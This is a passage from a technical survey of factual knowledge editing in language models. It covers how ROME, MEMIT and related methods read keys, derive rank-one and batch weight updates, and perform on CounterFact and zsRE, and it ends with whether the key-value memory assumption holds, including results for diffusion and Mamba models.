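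Descriptions of the key differ in the same way. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) describes the key as encoding the entity alone, and the value as encoding the relation and the attribute. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) describes the key as encoding the subject and relation together. In its own example, LeBron James playing basketball, the key cannot encode the relation if the prompt begins with the name and the key comes from the name's last token, because the relation comes after that token.

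### Keys in gated MLPs

For gated MLPs, *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) writes the key as

k = σ(W_gate u) ⊙ (W_up u),

where u is the input to the MLP and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The recipe for reading a key stays the same.

The keys are different, though. A GELU entry never falls below about −0.17, whereas a gated entry can be large with either sign, because W_up u can be positive or negative. Context can also shift both factors at once, and if each grows by 10%, the entry grows by 21%. Averaging over contexts has to come after multiplying the factors. If an entry's two factors are 0 and 2 in one context, and 2 and 0 in another, the entry is zero both times, so its average is zero, but multiplying the averaged factors would give 1.

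### What the value is supposed to contain

The key determines the value, which is the MLP's actual output, W times the key. Because W is linear, multiplying it by the averaged key gives the average of the outputs in the separate contexts.

The value's meaning is less clear. Yang and colleagues set out the usual description, in which each fact triple is one key-value pair. The key represents the subject, and the value encodes a property, meaning the relation and object together. Under this description, a model that knows ten facts about the Space Needle would have ten pairs with the same key but different values. A matrix gives only one output for each key, so it can't return all ten values separately. An outer-product memory returns their sum, and a least-squares memory returns their average.

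The account therefore makes more sense with one pair per subject, whose value is a bundle of attributes.

The vector read from one layer may contain only a small part of the bundle, because the MLP effect appeared only when ten layers acted together. It may also contain information outside the bundle, because the model has to predict the word after "Needle" and can use the same output to do so.

### Estimating the covariance

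Since nobody knows the stored keys, Meng and colleagues estimated C from ordinary text. They ran random Wikipedia articles through the model, collected 100,000 hidden vectors at the chosen layer, and averaged the product of each vector and its transpose. They used every token in the articles, including commas and words like "the", not just the last tokens of names.

This substitution assumes that the stored keys point in the same directions, in the same proportions, as hidden vectors do in running text. The assumption is reasonable if the aim is to disturb the model's ordinary behaviour as little as possible, because it gives common tokens more weight than rare ones. It is harder to justify for a memory of subjects and attributes, which would have a key for the Space Needle but none for a comma.

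How much two whitened keys overlap depends partly on the text used to compute C. The example keys for the Space Needle, (1, 0), and the Eiffel Tower, (0.6, 0.8), have a cosine of 0.6, and whitening with their own covariance reduces it to 0. If C instead comes from text whose hidden vectors have an average square of 4 in the first entry and 1 in the second, with no correlation between the two, the cosine after whitening is 0.35.

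### How far rewording moves a key

If a key represents a subject, it should stay much the same when the wording changes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, turned this into two conditions on an edit that stores a new value under a key k. For another key k′, they measure the whitened similarity

β = k′ᵀ C⁻¹ k.

Robustness requires β to reach some minimum for every key that belongs to the same fact, and specificity requires the size of β to stay below some maximum for every unrelated key.

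Both limits come from the scores the model gives candidate words. The edit has to erase the old answer's lead and put the new answer ahead. A longer value vector does this at a lower β, but it also lowers the maximum β allowed for unrelated keys. The derivation assumes only one attention layer between the edited layer and the output. Real edits pass through many layers, so the limits are more useful as a guide to what matters than as exact thresholds.

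Yan and colleagues divided β by the similarity of the original key to itself, so that an unchanged key scores 1.0. Under ROME's formula, a key that scores 0.4 receives 40% of the change that the edit makes to the original key's output.

The keys came from layer 5 of Llama-2 7B, a gated model, and the subjects from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of false facts for testing edits. GPT-4o mini supplied ten other names for each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". Rephrasing the subject or shuffling its tokens generally reduced similarity to the original key to below 0.4, and in some cases to the level of random keys. When 512 tokens of unrelated text were added, similarities ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

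The edits failed in a similar pattern. These are ROME's success rates, in per cent, for single edits in three models:

| Model | Original prompt | Rephrased subject | Shuffled subject | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.9 | 71.1 | 14.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 99.6 | 63.2 | 20.0 | 94.1 |

Not all of these failures count against the memory model. A shuffled name is no longer a name, so a memory that doesn't respond to it is arguably working correctly. A rephrased name is a different string, and W might well hold separate key-value pairs for "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia". But the result does rule out one key per subject, if "subject" means the thing in the world rather than its name.

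Long context is the fairest test because the name itself stays the same. In this test, the keys moved considerably, but about 90% of edits still worked in Llama-2. This is possible because recall requires only that the new answer rank first, and a fraction of the new value can be enough to put it ahead.

Yan and colleagues also showed that the shifting keys cause at least some of the failures. They trained a small add-on to move the keys of a subject's variants towards the edited key, without using the new answer in training. On variants left out of training, the add-on raised ROME's success rate in Llama-2 from 62.6% to 75.5% for rephrased subjects and from 13.7% to 28.7% for shuffled ones.

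In GPT-J, a subject's key also varies more with the prompt's wording at later layers. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a subject's keys in an original prompt and a rephrased one, for 500 pairs of prompts. The average cosine fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Edits at later layers also worked less well. In one set of questions, the edited model answered a rephrased question correctly 92.5% of the time after an edit at layer 5, 72.5% at layer 15 and 31.7% at layer 20. This is only a correlation, as later edits also leave the model fewer layers in which to use the new value. Still, it suggests a reason to prefer earlier layers, one that causal tracing does not supply.

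*See the Unseen* (Huang, Lei and colleagues, 2024), however, concluded that context shifts the hidden vectors of subjects only slightly. The paper compared hidden vectors at the subject's last token across 20,877 pairs of prompts and paraphrases from CounterFact, which shared the subject's name but little other wording. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, most entries of the vector barely changed. Inserting an opening bracket just before the subject, as a control, changed the vector more.

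These results differ from Yan and colleagues' partly because of how they were measured. Huang and colleagues pooled the individual entries and looked at their distribution. They didn't whiten the vectors or measure the angles between them. Whitening magnifies directions in which ordinary hidden vectors vary little, so a shift that looks small entry by entry can make up much of the whitened key. He and colleagues' cosine of 0.80 was also computed without whitening, so it isn't comparable with a whitened score of 0.4. It may also overstate how closely the keys match. Huang and colleagues found that most entries lie between −0.2 and 0, so even unrelated keys probably share a component that raises their cosine.

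The kind of context matters as well as its length. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, note that the openings used by MEMIT start with common words such as "The" or "Because" and have little influence on the fact being edited. They tested MEMIT edits after sentences that mention something related to the old answer, such as the iPhone before a question about Tim Cook's employer. Success was 90.9% with no context, 88.0% when the related word was common, and 72.7% when it was rare and so more distinctive. The drop may come from a shifted key, but the model can also attend directly to "iPhone" and get "Apple" from there.

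### How much of a key belongs to its subject

A key could be stable and still contain little information about its subject. In *SUIT*, Park and colleagues tried to separate the part of a key that identifies an entity from the part that many entities share. They collected keys for 10,000 entities and found the directions in which those keys are largest overall. For Llama-3 8B, they treated the top directions, which together account for 40% of the keys' total squared length, as shared and the rest as specific to the entity.

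They then tested this split on 5,000 entities from other datasets. In CounterFact, the specific part varied 2.6 times as much between entities as the shared part did, and in zsRE, a set of question-and-answer facts, it varied 4.5 times as much. These ratios probably overstate the contrast, because the specific part covers more directions.

The behaviour of edits is better evidence. After MEMIT edits, the shared part of the key accounted for 28% of the squared change in the layer's output on prompts about the edited subject, and 68% on prompts about neighbouring subjects, where change is unwanted. Removing more of the shared part from the key before an edit protected other facts better, but beyond a certain point the edits began to fail, so the edit needs some of the directions that subjects share.

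## Writing new pairs into the matrix

Once an editor has the key for the Space Needle, the next step is to change what the matrix returns for it. This is hard to do without also changing the outputs for the Eiffel Tower, commas and everything else the layer processes. The rule that ROME and MEMIT use comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which treats one layer of an image generator as a linear associative memory and shows how to overwrite a single pair in it.

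Such a layer takes in a grid of feature vectors, one for each location in the picture. In the paper's example, a key is the 512-entry vector at one location. Its value is the 3 × 3 patch of features that the layer produces around that location, with 9 × 256 = 2,304 entries. Similar things have similar keys in different pictures, so overwriting the value for the top of one church tower should change the towers in every picture the generator makes.

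### Deriving the rank-one edit

Call the new key k* and its value v*. The edited matrix is W + D, where D is the change. It has to return v* for k* while changing the outputs for the old keys k_i as little as possible. D therefore minimises

½ × the sum of |D k_i|² over the old keys, subject to (W + D) k* = v*.

Let r = v* − W k*, the change that the output needs. The constraint is then D k* = r. A Lagrange multiplier deals with it, here a vector Λ with one entry for each entry of the output. At the best D, no small change to D alters the quantity

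½ × the sum of |D k_i|² − Λ · (D k* − r)

to first order. The rest takes four steps.

1. Change D by a small matrix E. The first term changes by the sum of (D k_i) · (E k_i), and the second by Λ · (E k*).
2. These changes cancel for every E only if the sum of D k_i k_iᵀ equals Λ k*ᵀ. The sum of k_i k_iᵀ is the key covariance C, so D C = Λ k*ᵀ.
3. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ on the right gives D = Λ k*ᵀ C⁻¹. Since C is symmetric, this is the same as D = Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.
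4. Putting this D into the constraint gives Λ (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*) = r. The expression in brackets is a single number, so Λ = r / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*).

The edited matrix is W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, so the edit is rank-one. Bau and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that W is already the least-squares memory, but the derivation above doesn't require that assumption.

Every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k*. This vector depends only on the key and on C, so an editor can compute it before choosing the new value, such as Rome or Paris for the location of the Space Needle. The new value affects only Λ, which contains the multiplier for each row, positive or negative.

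The formula also implies that the squared changes in the old outputs sum to |r|² / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*). This sum is small if the new value is close to what the matrix already returned for that key, or if the key is long after whitening, meaning that it points in a direction where few old keys do.

### Moving the Space Needle to Rome

Suppose a least-squares memory stores two landmarks, the Space Needle with key k₁ = (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower with key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The matrix rows for Seattle, Paris and Rome are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (0, 0). Moving the Space Needle to Rome means lowering its Seattle score by 1 and raising its Rome score by 1, so the required change in its scores is r = (−1, 0, 1).

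A plain outer-product edit adds r k₁ᵀ to the matrix. This changes the Space Needle's scores to (0, 0, 1), as intended. But the Eiffel Tower's key has a dot product of 0.6 with k₁, so its scores also change by 0.6r, from (0, 1, 0) to (−0.6, 1, 0.6).

The corrected edit uses the direction C⁻¹k₁ = (1, −0.75). Its dot product with k₁ is 1, so the edit still fully changes the Space Needle's stored location to Rome. Its dot product with k₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the Eiffel Tower's scores stay at exactly (0, 1, 0).

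The zero is possible only when there are no more keys than dimensions. With the Colosseum added at (0, 1), no direction can change the output for k₁ and leave the outputs for both other keys unchanged. A plain edit then gives the Eiffel Tower 0.6 of the change and the Colosseum none of it, while the corrected edit gives them 0.37 and −0.29. The corrected edit disturbs the Colosseum more, but it lowers the sum of the squares from 0.36 to 0.22. Because the correction minimises this total, it may well disturb a particular key more than the plain edit would.

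### Rewriting an image generator

In an image generator, normalisation and other nonlinear steps follow the multiplication, so Bau and colleagues couldn't compute Λ from the formula. They searched for it by gradient descent while restricting the matrix's change to the direction C⁻¹k*, or to a few such directions when an edit involved several keys.

To test the restriction, they edited a generator of church images to replace domes with spires, then checked 10,000 images. With the restricted directions, 92% of dome pixels changed as intended, and the rest of the image changed by 0.02 on a scale of perceptual difference where 0 means identical. Optimising the same layer without the restriction changed 81% of dome pixels correctly and the rest of the image by 0.29. Fine-tuning the whole generator did worse on both measures, at 41% and 0.36.

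The restriction can also make an edit weaker. In a face generator, the restricted edit raised the share of smiling faces from 78% to 84%, while freely optimising the layer raised it to 91%. The restricted edit again did much less damage elsewhere (0.04 compared with 0.30).

Another experiment helps compare the per-neuron and distributed readings. The church generator sometimes drew watermarks copied from stock photographs. A sample of 1,000 pictures had 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most correlated with the text removed all the middle ones but left 6 at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left 4 and began to alter the churches. A rank-one edit, which can involve every unit a little, removed all the watermarks with few other changes.

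### How ROME finds the new value

With pictures, a user can copy a spire from one image and paste it into another, and the copied features supply the value. Nobody knows what the vector for "is in Rome" looks like, so a user can't copy it this way. Meng and colleagues instead use the rest of the language model to define it.

ROME runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" through GPT-2 XL and replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z. The later layers then compute as usual and give some probability to "Rome". Gradient descent adjusts z, leaving all the weights alone, to reduce a loss with two parts:

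- the negative log-probability of the new object, averaged over copies of the prompt with different random openings
- the change in the model's predictions after a prompt of the form "The Space Needle is a", measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are).

The second part of the loss is meant to keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower. The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05, which would correspond to a probability of about 95% for the new object if the second part were zero. ROME puts the final z, called v*, into the rank-one formula with the averaged key and the covariance from Wikipedia text. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

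In the classical memories, Kohonen and Anderson started with the values they wanted to store, whereas ROME searches for a value, v*, that makes later layers produce "Rome". In GPT-2 XL, v* has 1,600 free entries and only a few conditions to meet, so many vectors would probably work, and the one the search finds need not resemble the values that training produced.

The edit also has to replace the whole output for the subject, including any other information that output carries. The "[subject] is a" prompt protects only part of that information. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, one of the resulting texts connected the game with Microsoft Office, so the edit had changed what kind of thing it was as well as its developer.

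### ROME's scores

The first test used 10,000 question-and-answer facts from zsRE. After a single ROME edit, GPT-2 XL's top answer was the intended one in 99.8% of cases, up from 22.2% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well, at 99.6%, and two editors trained specifically on zsRE did better than ROME on reworded questions. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed near 24% for every method, but these facts were about random subjects, which an edit is unlikely to affect.

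CounterFact was designed to be harder. Its false facts start out improbable, and each comes with prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the old object, such as other places in Paris for an edit to the Eiffel Tower. The table shows results for 7,500 separate edits of GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the percentage of prompts on which the new object became more probable than the old one. The last column gives the percentage of neighbour prompts on which the old object correctly remained more probable than the new one.

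| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| KE trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
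| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Constrained fine-tuning limits how far any weight can move. Knowledge Neurons is the per-neuron method, and KE and MEND train a second network to predict the weight changes. Knowledge Neurons hardly worked. The other alternatives to ROME tended either to learn little more than the exact prompt or to give the new answer for the neighbours too. ROME was the only method to do well on all three measures, scoring 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9 in GPT-J.

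Making the new object more probable than the old one is a weak test of an edit, but the edits usually passed it by a wide margin. The new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompt and 63 points on reworded prompts.

The edited models could also use some of the new facts. After an edit placing Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include "the stunning Loch Lomond", which the edit hadn't mentioned. For 50 facts, fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent.

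### MEMIT's batch equation

ROME inserts one pair at a time. Later in 2022, Meng and colleagues derived MEMIT, which inserts a whole batch in one step. To do this, they dropped the requirement that each new pair be stored exactly. MEMIT adds the new pairs to the list of old ones and solves for the least-squares memory of the longer list.

Let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values as columns, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. If W is the least-squares memory of the old pairs, it satisfies the normal equation

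W K₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ.

The new matrix, W + D, has to satisfy the same equation for both lists together:

(W + D)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the old values, which nobody knows. What remains is

D (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − W K₁) K₁ᵀ.

Write R = V₁ − W K₁ for the changes that the new outputs need, one column per edit, and C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ. Then

D = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

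The first part, R K₁ᵀ, is an ordinary outer-product memory that stores the needed changes under the new keys. The inverse corrects for overlaps between the new and old keys and among the new keys themselves.

The old keys are unknown too, so MEMIT estimates C₀ as λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. Multiplying C by a constant has no effect in ROME because the constant cancels, but in MEMIT λ sets the weight of the old pairs relative to the new ones. λ is typically 15,000, which is equivalent to assuming that the layer holds 15,000 old pairs. A batch of 10,000 edits would then make up 40% of all the pairs.

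### Spreading the change over six layers

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. In GPT-J, it edits the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing identified and which all add to the same running vector. For each new fact, MEMIT first searches for a change to the running vector at layer 8 that makes the model produce the new object. It then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

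Editing layer 3 changes the inputs to layers 4 to 8, which changes their keys. MEMIT therefore runs the model again after editing each layer to collect new keys and measure the remaining gap. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust.

They compared the methods by making 10,000 edits to a single copy of GPT-J, with ROME making them one after another. The zsRE columns give the percentage of questions for which the model's top choice was correct. The CounterFact columns mean the same as in ROME's test.

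| Method | zsRE: edited | zsRE: reworded | zsRE: unrelated | CounterFact: edited | CounterFact: reworded | CounterFact: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME in sequence | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
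| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's three scores of about 50 on CounterFact are no better than random guessing, because the test only compares the probabilities of two objects. Together with its 0.9% on unrelated zsRE questions, they indicate that the sequence of edits had wrecked the model. ROME still worked well after 10 edits but had begun to degrade by 32, as the damage from successive edits built up. Fine-tuning's 99.4% is also misleading, because the fine-tuned model's text had become extremely repetitive.

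MEMIT kept nearly all of its accuracy on unrelated zsRE questions but lost about ten points on CounterFact prompts about neighbouring subjects. Some relations, such as which sport an athlete plays or which company owns a product, were harder to edit without affecting these neighbours. When a batch mixed two relations, its score was close to the average of their separate scores. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, 10,000 CounterFact edits scored 97.2 for efficacy, 82.2 for generalization and 70.8 for specificity.

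### Hard and soft constraints

In 2024, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* separated MEMIT's equation from its method of spreading edits over several layers. Without that spreading, ROME and MEMIT both balance preservation, the squared change in the layer's outputs for old keys, against memorisation, the squared error on the new pairs. ROME minimises the preservation term under the hard constraint that the memorisation error is exactly zero. MEMIT makes the constraint soft by minimising λ times the preservation term plus the memorisation term.

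For a single edit to a single layer, the two solutions differ only in size. MEMIT's change points in the same direction, C⁻¹k*, but covers only a fraction of the distance:

s / (λ + s), where s = k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k* and C is the average of kkᵀ.

In the two-landmark example, if C is the sum over the two keys, s equals 1. With λ = 1, MEMIT would make half the change and leave the Space Needle with a score of 0.5 for both Seattle and Rome, because the old pair is still on the list and least squares averages two values that share a key. Lowering λ to 0.25 gives Rome 0.8 and Seattle 0.2. As λ approaches zero, MEMIT's edit approaches ROME's.

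The fraction may be well below 1 in real models. Averaged over the text used to estimate C, s equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. With λ = 15,000, one layer would produce 52% of its intended change for a key with average s. Spreading the change over six layers makes up some of the shortfall, since each layer's change is based on the gap left by the earlier ones. If every layer managed 52% of its share and the changes carried through unaltered, about 79% of the total would arrive by layer 8. The last token of a name is probably rarer than the average token, so its s and the fraction are probably higher.

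The framework paper compared MEMIT with a corrected version of ROME on 1,000 facts from CounterFact, editing one layer. In GPT-2 XL they performed almost identically, with both scoring 97.9% on reworded prompts and about 75% on prompts about neighbouring subjects. In Llama-2 7B, MEMIT did worse than ROME on reworded prompts (91.7% to 96.7%) but better on neighbouring subjects (82.8% to 80.8%). An edit that stops short of its target would produce this pattern.

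The paper also introduced EMMET, which inserts a batch under a hard constraint:

D = R (K₁ᵀ C₀⁻¹ K₁)⁻¹ K₁ᵀ C₀⁻¹.

This formula reduces to ROME's when there is only one edit. When there are several, the matrix in brackets contains the dot products between the whitened new keys. Inverting that matrix is numerically unstable if some of the keys are nearly the same, so EMMET first adds 0.1 to each diagonal entry.

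EMMET and MEMIT performed very similarly in batches of up to 10,000 edits. The paper attributes this to the key being only an average over several contexts, so storing its value exactly brings no benefit. A simpler explanation is that adding 0.1 to the diagonal turns EMMET's hard constraint back into a soft one, which makes its formula with a weight of λ on the old pairs identical to MEMIT's with a weight of 0.1λ. This also explains why the paper found that both methods reach the same best score but EMMET needs a larger weight to do so.

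The largest batches can't satisfy a hard constraint, because they contain 10,000 pairs and one output matrix in GPT-2 XL can recall at most 6,400 exactly. Some error has to remain, and the soft version spreads it over old and new pairs.

### The same equation in 2025 and 2026

The editors described so far date from 2020 to 2024, and researchers tested them mostly on models that are now old and small. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) applied the same equation to two newer models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. After 500 zsRE edits with MEMIT, Mistral gave the intended answer in 83.6% of cases and Qwen in 91.1%. With ROME, the figures were 1.3% and 19.3%.

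The paper also measured portability, which is meant to show whether an edit carries over to related questions. MEMIT scored between 54% and 55% in both models, but a fine-tuned Mistral that had learned only 40% of the edits still scored 49%. Much of the score evidently doesn't depend on the edits, which makes MEMIT's result hard to interpret.

The paper's own method, IntAttn-Edit, applies the same equation to attention. Attention also ends by multiplying a vector by an output matrix, so that vector can serve as a key and the product as its value. The method scales down each component's change according to how much that component contributed in causal tracing, so attention gets 10% of the weight in Mistral and 30% in Qwen. Success rose to 86.2% in Mistral and 92.1% in Qwen. The gain is small, but it shows that the equation isn't specific to MLPs.

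*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provided a more demanding test. Masked diffusion models start with a row of mask tokens where the answer should go and fill them in over several steps, in any order rather than left to right. Attention runs in both directions, so the key at "Needle" can depend on the words after it, including the relation, and even on the number of masks. The paper left MEMIT's equation unchanged and added masks to the prompts used to find keys and values.

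The paper edited 500 CounterFact facts in one batch and counted an edit as successful only if the new object appeared in the generated text. Edits succeeded in 91% of cases for the diffusion model LLaDA and 97% for Dream, also a diffusion model, compared with 99% and 100% for the left-to-right models LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. On reworded prompts, success fell to 56% for LLaDA and 51% for Dream, possibly because rewording the relation changes the key in these models even when the subject comes first.

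The best place to edit was still the subject's last token. In LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, 95% of edits worked there, compared with 68% at the subject's first token and 41% just after the subject. Every token in a diffusion model has access to the subject's whole name, so that access can't explain the last token's advantage, though it might in a left-to-right model.

Most new objects in CounterFact are a single token long. The paper tested longer ones on 200 facts of each length from KAMEL, another collection of facts. The table gives the percentage of successful edits. The corrected columns refer to a change in how the editor searches for the value.

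| Tokens in new object | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The uncorrected search optimises the value only for a fully masked answer, but during generation the model fills in one token and then has to predict the rest from a partly filled answer. To check that this was the problem, the paper took edits for which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from the fully masked answer, and then revealed one correct token. In 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the length, the model then got at least one remaining token wrong.

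The correction reveals random parts of the answer during the search, so the value has to work for partly filled answers too. It also gives the search more steps, but these alone raised LLaDA's success on four-token objects only from 27% to 39%, compared with 73% for the full correction. The formula for changing the weights stayed the same throughout, so most of the failures came from the values that the uncorrected search had produced.

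## Testing whether the trained matrix is a least-squares memory

The success of ROME and MEMIT doesn't support the assumption that training has left W as a least-squares memory of facts, because their formulas would work equally well on a matrix that had never stored a fact. Several other experiments might support it.

### What the derivations assume

On their project page about rewriting image generators, Bau and colleagues call this assumption the "optimality hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, each layer acts as an optimal linear associative memory, in which keys represent a context and values determine what to draw there. They infer that each rule the generator has learned occupies its own slot in the weights, the direction that the rank-one edit uses.

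Meng and colleagues carried the assumption over to language models. Their derivation of ROME's formula begins, "We assume that W is the optimal least-squares solution", and their derivation of MEMIT makes the same assumption. Both derivations use it only to obtain the normal equation W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ, where K contains the old keys and V the old values. This equation lets them cancel the unknown V.

### Every matrix is a perfect memory of its own outputs

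The following argument goes beyond those papers but needs only the normal equation. For any matrix W and any set of keys K, let the values be W's outputs for those keys, so that V = W K. Multiplying both sides on the right by Kᵀ gives V Kᵀ = W K Kᵀ, which is the normal equation. The recall error is zero, so W is a perfect least-squares memory of its own outputs.

Substituting V = W K into ROME's derivation therefore gives ROME's formula without assuming anything about training, and MEMIT's formula follows in the same way.

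An arbitrary matrix shows this at work. Let W have the rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), which are numbers with no meaning and no training behind them. Use the keys of the three landmarks, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and suppose an editor wants the first key to return (0, 2) instead of (2, 1). ROME's formula changes the rows of W to (0, −0.41) and (2, 2.71), with these results:

| Key | Output before | Output after |
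|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 3) | (−0.33, 3.37) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−0.41, 2.71) |

The total squared change over the three keys is 6.10, compared with 6.80 for a plain outer-product edit. No matrix that returns (0, 2) for the first key has a smaller total. The edit succeeds completely even though the matrix held no facts.

W also doesn't determine which values it is supposed to store. The first entries of the three original outputs are 2, 0.4 and −1. Trying to store 2.6, −0.6 and −0.2 instead would give the same best-fitting row, (2, −1), but with some recall error. Adding any multiple of (0.6, −1, 0.8) to the three values leaves that row unchanged, so infinitely many lists of values lead to the same least-squares memory. With 15,000 keys of 6,400 entries each in one layer of GPT-2 XL, the values for each output entry could vary in at least 8,600 independent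 directions without changing W.

A successful edit is therefore evidence that editors can write to W, but it provides little evidence about how training stored anything. Meng and colleagues, however, argued that inserting a fact so that it carries over to new wordings and leaves other subjects unchanged "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms". To support this, they tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to new wordings best around layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified. Edits to attention in late layers only made the model repeat the new object. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

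The editing results are evidence about where facts are stored, because the algebra guarantees that the formula can write to any matrix, but not that later layers will make good use of what it writes. The results don't establish how training stored the facts. Edits at layer 18 may carry over well because later layers take a subject's attributes from there, and that could be true whatever rule training followed in putting them there.

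### Whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues averaged tracing and editing results over many facts before comparing them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them for each fact separately. If editing works by replacing a stored pair, a fact should be easiest to edit at the layers where its own trace is strongest.

They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured what share of the lost probability came back. They then edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers, from layer 1 to the last layer, 28. They scored each edit by the rise in the new object's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

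At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with stronger traces had slightly lower edit scores, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, the strength of the trace alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

These percentages need some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. The choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because it separates that layer from the rest, and there was little other variation for the trace to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on reworded prompts and on neighbouring subjects, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL, to zsRE or to a different way of locating facts.

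They also changed the editing task to bring it closer to tracing. They tried erasing facts, since knowing where a fact is might matter more for erasing it than for replacing it. They also tried strengthening facts the model already had, and replacing the right answer with the one the model gives when noise hides the subject. In the task closest to tracing, the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite that noise. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, the trace explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

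Many facts had strong traces outside layers 4 to 9, the layers these methods usually edit in GPT-J. Edits within that range still changed those facts, so a successful edit at layer 6 can't show that layer 6 held the old fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Meng and colleagues can reply that they expected something like this, since they conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, edits should work across a wide range of layers. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the subject's last token. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information, while editing shows where best to intervene. These findings remove one of the main reasons for believing the least-squares assumption,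 but they don't refute it, since the matrix at layer 6 could be a least-squares memory of whatever that layer contributes.

### The same edit in Mamba

Mamba is a language model with no attention and no MLPs. In each block, the matrix W_a feeds a path that brings in information from earlier tokens, and W_g feeds a gate. The block multiplies the two results entry by entry, and the matrix W_o turns the product into the vector that the block adds to the running vector. W_o is therefore the closest counterpart to an MLP's output matrix.

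In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied ROME to each of these matrices in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using 2,000 CounterFact facts. All three gave high combined scores over a range of early to middle layers, and W_o did best overall. In early layers, edits to W_a carried over poorly to new wordings. Edits to W_g suddenly got worse at some middle layers, and edits to both W_g and W_o did worse after about layer 43.

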